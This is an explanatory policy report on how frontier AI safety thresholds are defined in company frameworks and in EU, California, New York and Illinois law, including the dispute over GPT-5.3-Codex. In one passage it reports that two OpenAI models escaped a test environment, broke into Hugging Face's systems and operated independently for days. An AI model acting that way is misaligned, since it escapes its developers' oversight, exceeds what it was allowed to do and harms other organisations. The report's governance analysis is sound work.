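# How precisely safety requirements and capability thresholds for frontier AI can be specified

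## What are the parts of a safety rule for frontier AI?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A few companies build these models, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The abilities that make a model useful to a chemist or a programmer could also help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, so governments and the companies have adopted conditional rules, under which a developer must take a certain precaution once its model can do a certain dangerous thing. Some of these rules are laws, and others are part of a safety framework, which is a company's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. The precautions are called safeguards, and examples include blocking dangerous answers and protecting the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) from theft.

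Anthropic published the first company framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy's principle as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies within months, and more than a dozen companies did the same after a summit in Seoul in May 2024. California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and the European Union (the code of practice under its AI Act) then moved towards requiring such frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its policy, partly because its thresholds had proved hard to apply.

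The Seoul summit produced the nearest thing to a common template. On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to voluntary commitments. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an archive copy of the text, lists eight of them. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", to explain how it chose them, and to assess whether a model had breached them. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. The companies could define thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk, by the safeguards in place or by the setting in which it is used. The text ends with the condition that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached", but does not specify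 who should be able to assess this. At the same summit 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

### One rule, six parts

A complete safety rule has to settle six matters. The rule "If a model can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon, protect it to level X" touches on only three of them.

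| Part | In the example | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | "a model" | Every model, or only frontier models? Only the company that trained it, or also one that adapts it? |
| Trigger | "can substantially help a novice make a biological weapon" | How much help is substantial? Who is a novice? Help compared with what? |
| Test | Nothing | Which experiment, and what score? |
| Required response | "protect it to level X" | Against which attackers, and by what date? |
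| Who decides | Nothing | The developer, a regulator or an independent auditor? |
| What follows a breach | Nothing | A fine, withdrawal of the model, a public notice, or no consequence? |

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, explain that a rule can be under-inclusive and miss dangerous models, or over-inclusive and cover harmless ones. Developers also have to know that a rule applies before they must comply with it. Because abilities can appear unpredictably during training, a duty that starts before training cannot depend on what the model will be able to do afterwards. The set of models that count as "frontier" can also change without any amendment to the rule. The Seoul text covers models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, point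 out that an earlier definition said "today's most advanced models". Without "today's", the set of covered models changes with each major release.

The trigger in the example depends on the word "help". The technical term is uplift, which means how much a model improves a person's chance of success over a stated baseline without it. Suppose a novice succeeds once in 100 attempts with the tools of 2023, three times with the tools on the market today, and four times with the new model. The uplift is three percentage points over the 2023 baseline but only one over today's, so the model would exceed a two-point threshold only if the rule used the 2023 baseline.

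Companies use different baselines. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body of frontier developers, found that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it assessed a model before safeguards, while Microsoft and Meta compared a model with the tools currently available. A fixed baseline can put a careful company at a disadvantage if its rivals go ahead with weaker safeguards, but a moving one allows what the Forum calls "risk creep". In the invented case, five successive models could each add one point without crossing the threshold, and after all five the novice would be five points more likely to succeed.

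Someone then has to operationalise the trigger by turning its description into a measurement with a pass mark. The measurement is usually a capability evaluation, a test of what a model can do. Its result depends on elicitation, which is the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability with prompts, tools and extra training. If they make too little effort, the test can underestimate a strong model.

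"Level X" includes a further threshold. As the Frontier Model Forum describes current practice, a company first asks whether the model has an ability that could enable extreme harm, and then whether the model, with its safeguards in place, is acceptable to deploy or train further. The second question takes a good deal of judgement, because the answer depends on the model's abilities, the expected strength of the safeguards and the resilience of society. Some responses have yet to be written. In 2023 Anthropic defined its lower safeguard levels in detail but left the higher ones largely undefined, because the models that would need them were several generations away.

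Under the Seoul commitments, each company assesses whether the remaining risk stays below thresholds it set itself, with input from governments "as appropriate". A law can instead give the decision to a regulator and attach consequences. Schuett and colleagues distinguish measures that apply in advance, such as a licence or a compulsory safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), from measures that follow a violation, such as fines, liability for damage or removal from the market. A voluntary framework has no such sanctions of its own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of AI risks, cites a study which found that companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

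### Compute, capability and risk as triggers

A compute threshold is a trigger set by the number of calculations used to train a model. These are counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetical steps such as multiplications. The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order used 10²⁶. A developer can forecast the number before training starts, so it can tell in advance whether a model will cross the threshold. But compute is a poor guide to danger. Koessler and colleagues treat it as an imperfect proxy for capability, and capability as an imperfect proxy for risk. They would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models for closer examination.

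Training compute is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's abilities. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that better algorithms keep lowering the compute a given ability requires, and that developers can stay under a threshold by reusing an existing model or training a new one on its outputs. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) argues that a model below the threshold may also match one above it if its operator lets it work longer on each answer. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10²⁴ in one that reasons at length or samples many answers. None of the compute thresholds that paper surveyed attaches a duty to compute used when the model is answering.

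A capability threshold is a described level of ability that triggers a duty once a model reaches it. The rule about the novice contains one. Such a threshold is more closely related to harm than a count of calculations is, but testers can check it only once there is a model to test. It does not account for how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, or how well prepared their targets are. Koessler and colleagues observed in 2024 that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm and seldom asked how likely that harm was. Leaving out likelihood can make a threshold too strict.

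A risk threshold sets a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. Other industries have such limits. In US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Aviation regulators can draw on accident data and a good understanding of how failures happen. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that frontier AI has no comparable record and may fail in unprecedented ways.

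Quantities closer to the harm matter more but are harder to estimate. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies decide how much risk is acceptable, use that decision to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on those thresholds in practice. The Frontier Model Forum reports that capability thresholds are the most common type in company frameworks, but that how to determine whether a model has crossed one is still an open question.

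### Three senses of "precise"

People who ask for precise thresholds may want wording that competent readers interpret the same way, a measurement that decides whether a threshold has been crossed, or a result that an outsider can check. A rule can have one of these without the others.

Suppose a drafter replaces "substantially help a novice" with "at least 30 of 100 adults without laboratory training complete a listed procedure with the model's help, and no more than 10 of 100 complete it without the model." The new wording is clear, but testing a model against it means recruiting the adults, running the laboratory and waiting for results. With groups of this size, chance alone could also determine which side of the threshold a close result falls on.

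Once Anthropic's models could pass most of the biology tests that it could run quickly, the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. Passing those tests was not strong evidence that the risk was high, either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, and it concedes that its uncertainty made a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

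A compute threshold has clear wording, and the developer's training records usually settle whether a model exceeds it, but outsiders without those records can only estimate. Outsiders also cannot verify the result when a company runs a decisive test in private and publishes only the result. A third-party audit, in which an independent body checks a company's safety claims, could provide that verification, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of compliance remain limited and that no standardised audits exist.

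A rule can be precise in all three senses without being a good one. "A score above 80 per cent on a published biology exam" is clear, the score determines whether a model meets it, and anyone with access to the model can repeat the exam. But a model might pass and be of no practical use to a novice in a laboratory.

### Rules, standards and the edges of words

In legal theory, *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow 1992) distinguishes rules, whose content lawmakers set in advance, from standards, whose content a court or regulator settles afterwards, when applying them to what someone has done. A limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. (Schuett and colleagues use the same example but call standards "principles".) The rule about the novice combines the two. "Substantially" works as a standard, while "level X" works as a rule if some document spells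 out the level.

Kaplow compares rules and standards by cost. Rules usually cost more to create, because someone must work out the right content beforehand. Standards cost more to use, because everyone who acts under them, and every judge, must work out what they require each time. So if a rule costs *F* more to write than a standard and saves *c* per application, the rule is cheaper overall once the number of applications exceeds *F*/*c*. If the extra cost is 100 and the saving is 2, the rule is cheaper after 50 applications.

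This reasoning seems to favour standards for frontier AI, because few companies make the important decisions, they make them rarely, and a rule that goes out of date must be redrafted. But two considerations besides drafting costs favour rules. Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to comply with a command when they can easily find out what it requires. And a standard whose meaning is settled only after the event offers little protection against irreversible harm.

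Kaplow's encyclopedia entry *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012) treats how detailed a command is separately from when its content is set. A rule can be crude, such as a single compute threshold for every kind of model, and a regulator can apply a standard in fine detail.

Careful drafting cannremove every doubt about what a rule covers. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagined a rule that forbids vehicles in a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is unclear whether it covers a bicycle, roller skates or a toy car. General words have "a core of settled meaning" and around it "a penumbra of debatable cases", where someone has to take responsibility for a decision that the words do not settle. In the biological rule, a person who never studied science is a novice, but a nurse, a home brewer or a second-year biology student falls in the penumbra.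 Longer definitions reduce these doubts but cannot end them, because they also consist of general words.

In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961), Hart traces the problem to two handicaps that every lawmaker has. Lawmakers don't know what situations will arise, and as a result their aims are only partly settled. If a model could run an automated laboratory by itself, for example, and a novice only typed the request, it would be unclear whether the model had "helped a novice", because the drafter never chose between keeping expertise from amateurs and preventing the weapon by any route.

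A rule can give the wrong result even in its core, where its words clearly apply. Schauer (2008) recounts Lon Fuller's reply to Hart, in which some patriots want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but banning it would not make the park more peaceful. Similarly, a large model with only harmless abilities can exceed a compute threshold even though regulating it would not serve the threshold's purpose.

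Hart thought exact rules work where one feature of an act nearly always outweighs the rest, as with killing. Where cases vary too much for that, a legislature can set a broad standard, such as "safe systems of work", have an expert body specify what counts as safe in each industry, and suspend penalties until it has done so. Schuett and colleagues propose a similar approach for frontier AI, which is to start mostly with principles, have regulators and third parties closely monitor how developers comply, urgently build up the regulators' expertise, and write more of the requirements as rules over time. They assume that regulators, despite their limited expertise and access to information, can judge a company's practices better than they can draft detailed rules. They accept that anyone who rejects their assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules from the start.

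## How exactly do existing laws say who is covered and what they must do?

Lawmakers have so far written exact rules about which developers must comply and much looser ones about what those developers must do. Four laws set duties for developers of frontier models: the European Union's AI Act, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

In December 2026, only the EU and California laws apply. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*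 (2026) reports. The legislature then replaced much of the text with California's, and the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its law in July 2026. Some of its duties begin on 1 January 2027, but those on safety frameworks and audits begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

| | European Union | California | New York | Illinois |
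|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force | Starts January 2027 | Starts January 2027; frameworks and audits January 2028 |
| Compute threshold | 10²⁵ FLOP, as a presumption | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations | Follows the California model |
| Who must have a framework | Providers of models with "systemic risk" | Developers above the compute threshold with revenue over $500 million | As in California | "Large frontier developers" |
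| Severe harm | Described in words, without figures | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | Closely follows California | Closely follows California |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | A fine, with a separate maximum for repeat violations |

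### Who is covered

The AI Act regulates general-purpose models with "systemic risk" and does not use the word "frontier". Its basic test is relative. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Article 3(64) covers models whose capabilities "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" ones. Article 51(2) then presumes that a model has such capabilities once its training has used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold. In Kaplow's terms this is a standard with a rule attached, and the rule settles most cases with little effort. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a model counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²³ FLOP and generates text, images or video. The guidelines also give a developer two weeks to notify the Commission after crossing the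 10²⁵ threshold.

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, defines a frontier model as a "foundation model" trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Because this threshold is part of the definition, regulators cannot add a dangerous model trained with fewer operations. In its findings, the legislature acknowledges that smaller developers may pose catastrophic risks in future and that it may then need to pass another law. The definition is still partly vague, because a foundation model must be "trained on a broad data set" and "designed for generality of output". It is unclear whether a very large model that predicts only protein structures would qualify.

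SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer above the compute threshold must publish basic facts about each new model, report serious incidents and avoid false statements about catastrophic risk. Only "large" frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, must also have a safety framework. A start-up could therefore raise several billion dollars and train one of the strongest models in the world without needing a framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

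Legislators have also tried to define scope by cost. The first version of the RAISE Act covered models that had used more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. A Michigan bill has no compute threshold. It applies to developers that spent at least $100 million over the previous year, including at least $5 million on a single model, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. A fixed dollar threshold is easy to state, but the same training costs less as chips become cheaper, so a model as strong as one covered today could fall below it a few years later.

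### What counts as severe harm

California's definition of catastrophic risk combines exact figures with general terms. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

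The figures are of little help before an incident has happened, because a developer deciding whether to release a model does not know how many people it will harm and must judge whether harm on that scale is foreseeable. The number 50 does set how bad an outcome the developer has to consider. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) starts from a much higher level. It counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars.

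SB 53 disregards information that is already public in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". This exclusion is relevant to the choice of baseline for measuring uplift, because a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer. It therefore blocks one route to "risk creep", the gradual increase in risk that a moving baseline allows.

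The original RAISE bill had a narrower causation test than SB 53. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, notes that the bill required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities and the developer's conduct to be a "substantial factor". SB 53 has neither condition. The EU's definition of systemic risk has no casualty figure. It refers to significant effects on the European market, arising from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, that can spread at scale.

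The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, narrows this to a few kinds of risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet both the Code and California's SB 53, covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, and harmful manipulation, such as election interference. SB 53 lists no equivalent of manipulation. OpenAI calls its work on that risk "exploratory" and gives no capability tiers for it.

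### Estimating training compute

A common estimate of training compute is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (another word for the model's weights) and D is the number of tokens, the fragments of words in the training text. For each token, the model performs about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction, or 2 × N operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice that, or 4 × N.

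Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

C ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

The AI Act presumes that this model has systemic risk because its training compute was 3.6 times the European threshold. SB 53 does not cover it because that compute was only 36 per cent of California's threshold. To reach 10²⁶ FLOP with the same number of parameters, the developer would need about 42 trillion tokens. An error of a fifth in either input would not change either result, so a rough estimate is enough for a model this far from both thresholds.

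The estimate is less dependable when a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, because N then counts only the parameters in use. If the model above used 40 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, the estimate would fall to 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below both thresholds. An outsider who knew the model's total size but not the fraction in use could be wrong by a factor of ten, as large as the difference between the European and Californian thresholds.

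SB 53 also counts training after the first run, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which the model attempts a task and receives rewards for good attempts). The developer in the example could add up to 6.4 × 10²⁵ operations in this later training before the law covered the model. The simple formula does not give the number of operations used in reinforcement learning, because the model also has to generate its attempts, and outsiders seldom know how many it made.

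The text is less clear about a company that adapts someone else's model. It defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the threshold amount of compute, which suggests that only the company's own compute counts. But the counting rule includes "the original training run" of a "preceding foundation model" and does not specify who must have carried out that run. A lawyer could argue that a small company becomes a frontier developer by lightly adjusting a 10²⁶-FLOP model. If that company has little revenue, the consequence is modest, since it would have to make the basic disclosures and report incidents but would not need a framework.

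When a developer uses distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs, whether the new model is covered can depend on which compute the rule counts. Suppose a developer trains a model of 40 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens written by the 400-billion-parameter model. By the same formula, the training takes 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about a quarter of the European threshold. Generating the tokens takes the larger model about 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the rule counts that too, the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ FLOP, just over the threshold. Neither figure includes the compute used to train the larger model.

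The count also excludes compute used when a model runs. The 400-billion-parameter model performs about 8 × 10¹¹ operations for each token it writes. An answer of 1,000 tokens therefore takes 8 × 10¹⁴ operations, and producing 100,000 tokens of reasoning first takes about a hundred times as many. The added reasoning may make the answer far better, but it doesn't change the model's legal status.

These gaps affect real models. Rijo cites the research group Epoch AI, which counted 33 publicly disclosed models from 12 developers at or above 10²⁵ FLOP by June 2025, and far fewer above 10²⁶. In October 2025 Carnegie Endowment (2025) pointed out that SB 53 would not cover the latest models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack and jailbreak than comparable American ones. This shows that a compute threshold can exclude the developers whose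 precautions most need attention, though the tests found weak safeguards and did not show that the models could cause a catastrophe.

SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. It can only recommend changes, which the legislature would have to make.

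### Defining the frontier by performance

A law could instead compare models with one another. The Frontier Model Forum, as quoted by Rijo, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms all others "widely deployed for at least 12 months", judged by ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

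These definitions often cover the same models. Suppose the best widely deployed model scored 60 on some agreed scale a year ago and the best one today scores 80. A new model that scores 65 is a frontier model under the Forum's definition because it beats every model that has been in wide use for a year. It also meets the definition of Brundage and colleagues because the state of the art a year ago was 60. The definitions can give different results if a company already had an unreleased model that scored 70 at that time. The Forum's definition doesn't count that model because nobody had deployed it widely. But if "state of the art" includes models that companies keep in-house, the new model is more than a year behind and doesn't meet Brundage and colleagues' definition.

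A relative definition can catch a distilled model or one that reasons for a long time, because it depends on how well the model performs. But it loses most of the convenience of a compute threshold. Somebody has to choose the benchmarks, and a model may lead in programming while lagging in biology. A developer cannot know before training how good its rivals' models will be when it finishes. A model that could help someone make a weapon also stops counting as frontier once enough better models exist, even though it can still help just as well.

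How precise a definition needs to be depends on its use. An auditor deciding which companies need the closest scrutiny can tolerate some doubtful cases, but a company facing a fine needs to know in advance whether the rules cover it. The AI Act addresses this by combining a relative test with a numerical threshold. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP know that they must notify the Commission, and the Commission can still apply the rules to a strong model trained with less. A developer just below the threshold therefore cannot be certain that it will stay outside the rules.

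### Who writes the safety rules

SB 53 is much less exact about safety. A large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing how it approaches ten topics, including its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of its model weights and the risks of using models internally. The law specifies no test, no pass mark and no capability that must trigger a safeguard. Moses (2026) writes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, "Nothing sets a substantive standard a frontier model must meet before release".

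The procedural duties are much more definite. The developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to alert an authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. It must review the framework at least once a year and publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. Every three months, or on "another reasonable schedule" that the developer specifies, it must also send the Office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

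Under SB 53, a large developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework" faces a civil penalty, which only the Attorney General can sue for. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it also means that the same conduct can be lawful at one company and unlawful at another. Suppose company A promises to withhold any model that scores above 80 per cent on a named biology test, and company B promises to weigh test results "in the light of all the evidence". If both release a model that scores 85 per cent, company A has broken the law but company B probably hasn't.

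European law specifies more of the procedure. The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity. OpenAI says that, to follow the Code, it sorts models into risk tiers, decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable after allowing a safety margin, and records its reasons in a report on the model. For its most capable models, it considers every six months whether to update that report. The company still decides what level of risk is acceptable, and its framework gives no figure for that level or for the margin. The framework describes the finding that a model has crossed a threshold as "a holistic judgment" on all the evidence.

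### Why legislators chose "trust but verify"

The main justification is uncertainty about what to require. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) set out the "trust but verify" principle that SB 53 adopted. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, explains the principle as an answer to an "evidence dilemma". Legislators who act too early may entrench rules that do not work, but waiting may expose society to serious harm. SB 53 therefore makes companies disclose evidence that can inform later rules. It lets them design their own safety practices because they hold much of the technical expertise, and it tasks public bodies with verifying their claims.

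CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the more demanding state proposals failed and that modest ones "that mirror industrial practice" became law. Companies that already had safety frameworks could easily accept a requirement to have one.

The evidence dilemma is a good reason to keep a particular biology test out of a statute, since the test might be useless within a year, but a weaker reason to leave out checks on the companies. A legislature can require that an outsider see the results without knowing which test is best, and Illinois has since required this. Ziosi treats the frameworks' level of detail as a choice California still has to make, and argues that SB 53 should not settle the matter.

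### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

An early test of California's approach came in February 2026 and depended on the wording of one company's framework. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, and treated it as its first model with "High" cybersecurity capability. The company had no definitive proof that the model was that capable, but could not rule it out.

The *Preparedness Framework* tabulates the threshold, associated risk and required safeguards for each capability level. For High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column requires protection against misalignment (a model working against its developers' intentions) "for large-scale internal deployment", with no further condition. According to the risk column, however, a model able to bypass technical controls could undermine OpenAI's oversight "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long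 series of actions without human direction.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI broke SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied (Nolan, 2026). It read its framework as requiring the safeguards only for models with both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, and said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy. OpenAI had already made this point in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, where it called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and promised to make the intended meaning more explicit.

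Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode replied that the documents did not look ambiguous to him. The text better supports his reading, because the requirement is in the column for requirements and the qualifying phrase is in the column that explains the risk. OpenAI's reading has some support in a second table, which lists long-range autonomy as a capability still under study. The "potential response" in that entry is a report on misalignment safeguards if the model is also High in any tracked category, so the entry does pair the two capabilities. But if misalignment safeguards were required only when both were present, the separate requirement in the cybersecurity row would add very little.

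Even OpenAI's version of the rule would have been hard to apply. The company admitted in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations and thresholding" for long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore could not prove that the model lacked this ability. The system card also reports that US government testers saw the model still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. This weakens the finding that the model lacked long-range autonomy, though it does not prove the model had it as the framework defines it, which includes deceiving people when an attack requires it. OpenAI also acknowledged that it monitored internal use after the fact, and that this would not have been adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

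The good-faith clause in SB 53 would cover only part of such a case. It protects a company that makes a false statement about its compliance if the statement was honest and reasonable. The text has no such exception for the separate offence of failing to comply with one's own framework, so a court would probably have to decide what the framework meant. As far as the public record shows, no court has been asked to do so, and the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

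The question came up again in July 2026, when two later OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. The models reportedly operated independently for days (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, argued that OpenAI could no longer rely on its models' lack of autonomy and asked where the safeguards were. OpenAI said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

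### Objections to self-written rules

If a company can break the law only by breaking its own promises, it has a reason to promise less. Gallagher makes this objection on behalf of the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. Her main example is Anthropic, which published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. She describes the compliance framework as significantly thinner, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. Anthropic describes the framework as an account of how it assesses and mitigates the main catastrophic risks, built on practices it had followed for years.

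OpenAI made a similar division after the February dispute. On 28 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The cyber tiers repeat much of the language of the older *Preparedness Framework* but omit the disputed requirement for misalignment safeguards. OpenAI says the *Preparedness Framework* remains the foundation of its approach and may go beyond what the law requires. A company that breaks a promise made only in such a policy may no longer be failing to comply with its legal framework. It could still break SB 53 by misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk, though the good-faith exception would then apply.

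The companies may have split their documents for reasons other than avoiding liability. A voluntary policy can include experimental commitments that a careful lawyer would keep out of a binding one, and combining the two might have produced a single weak document. Whatever the reason, the more detailed promises are now harder for the state to enforce than the less detailed ones.

Gallagher also argues that the penalties are too small. California's maximum of $1 million is 0.2 per cent of the revenue of the smallest company that must have a framework. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, roughly the rate she reports for Anthropic, it is 0.005 per cent. The European maximum for the same company would be $600 million. California's limit applies to each violation, so repeated breaches could cost more, but the statute does not specify whether an inadequate safeguard is one violation,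 one per model or one per day.

Illinois has tried to strengthen verification with the first law in the United States to require an annual independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" (quoted in Crowell & Moring, *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*), although no standardised audits of frontier AI exist yet. The developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary, including documents that it redacted for the public. Gallagher doubts that this is enough. She writes that Anthropic's compliance framework is easy to satisfy, so an auditor would probably find that the company had followed it.

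The amended RAISE Act gives New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to make and enforce rules. The department could use this power to specify what a framework must contain without waiting for the legislature. This is close to Hart's model, in which an expert body makes a broad statute more exact over time.

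## How do AI companies word their capability thresholds?

SB 53 lets each developer define the capabilities that trigger a safeguard, and European law gives developers much of the same choice, so the important wording is in the companies' own frameworks. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026. OpenAI uses its *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025, but promised to revise that framework in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The thresholds given below for Google DeepMind come from the September 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework*.

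A threshold for misuse has four elements: the person the model helps, the task, the baseline without the model, and the size of the effect. OpenAI has two levels for each risk, High and Critical. Google DeepMind's weapons threshold also covers radiological and nuclear weapons, which the other two companies' biological thresholds leave out.

| Threshold | Who is helped | Task | Baseline | Size of effect |
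|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Obtain and deploy a chemical or biological weapon with "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | None stated | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Design and deploy a novel weapon from start to finish | For example, the best AI models of 2023 | Replaces a world-leading specialist |
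| OpenAI, biology, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant technical background | Create a known biological or chemical threat | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables the task |
| OpenAI, biology, Critical | An expert, or nobody | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or have the model complete the whole production cycle itself | None stated | Enables the expert, or needs no human |
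| Google DeepMind, weapons | Actors with low to medium resources | Standard attack scenarios | No generative AI | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not stated | Automate whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws | Existing bottlenecks | Removes the bottlenecks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Nobody; the model acts | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems, or devise and carry out novel attacks | None stated | Needs no human, or only a general goal |
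| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not stated | High-impact cyberattacks | No generative AI | "Sufficient" uplift for additional expected harm at severe scale |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | | | |

### Biological thresholds

The companies describe the people a model might help in similar terms, but their descriptions would lead to different experiments. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, so a person who has never studied biology or chemistry may not count. Anthropic gives the example of someone with an undergraduate science degree, which would include a physicist. Physicists would probably start from a lower success rate than biologists and might gain more from the same model. Google DeepMind classifies people by resources instead of training, and its wording leaves unclear whether a lone virologist with little money is more or less capable than a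 rich group of amateurs.

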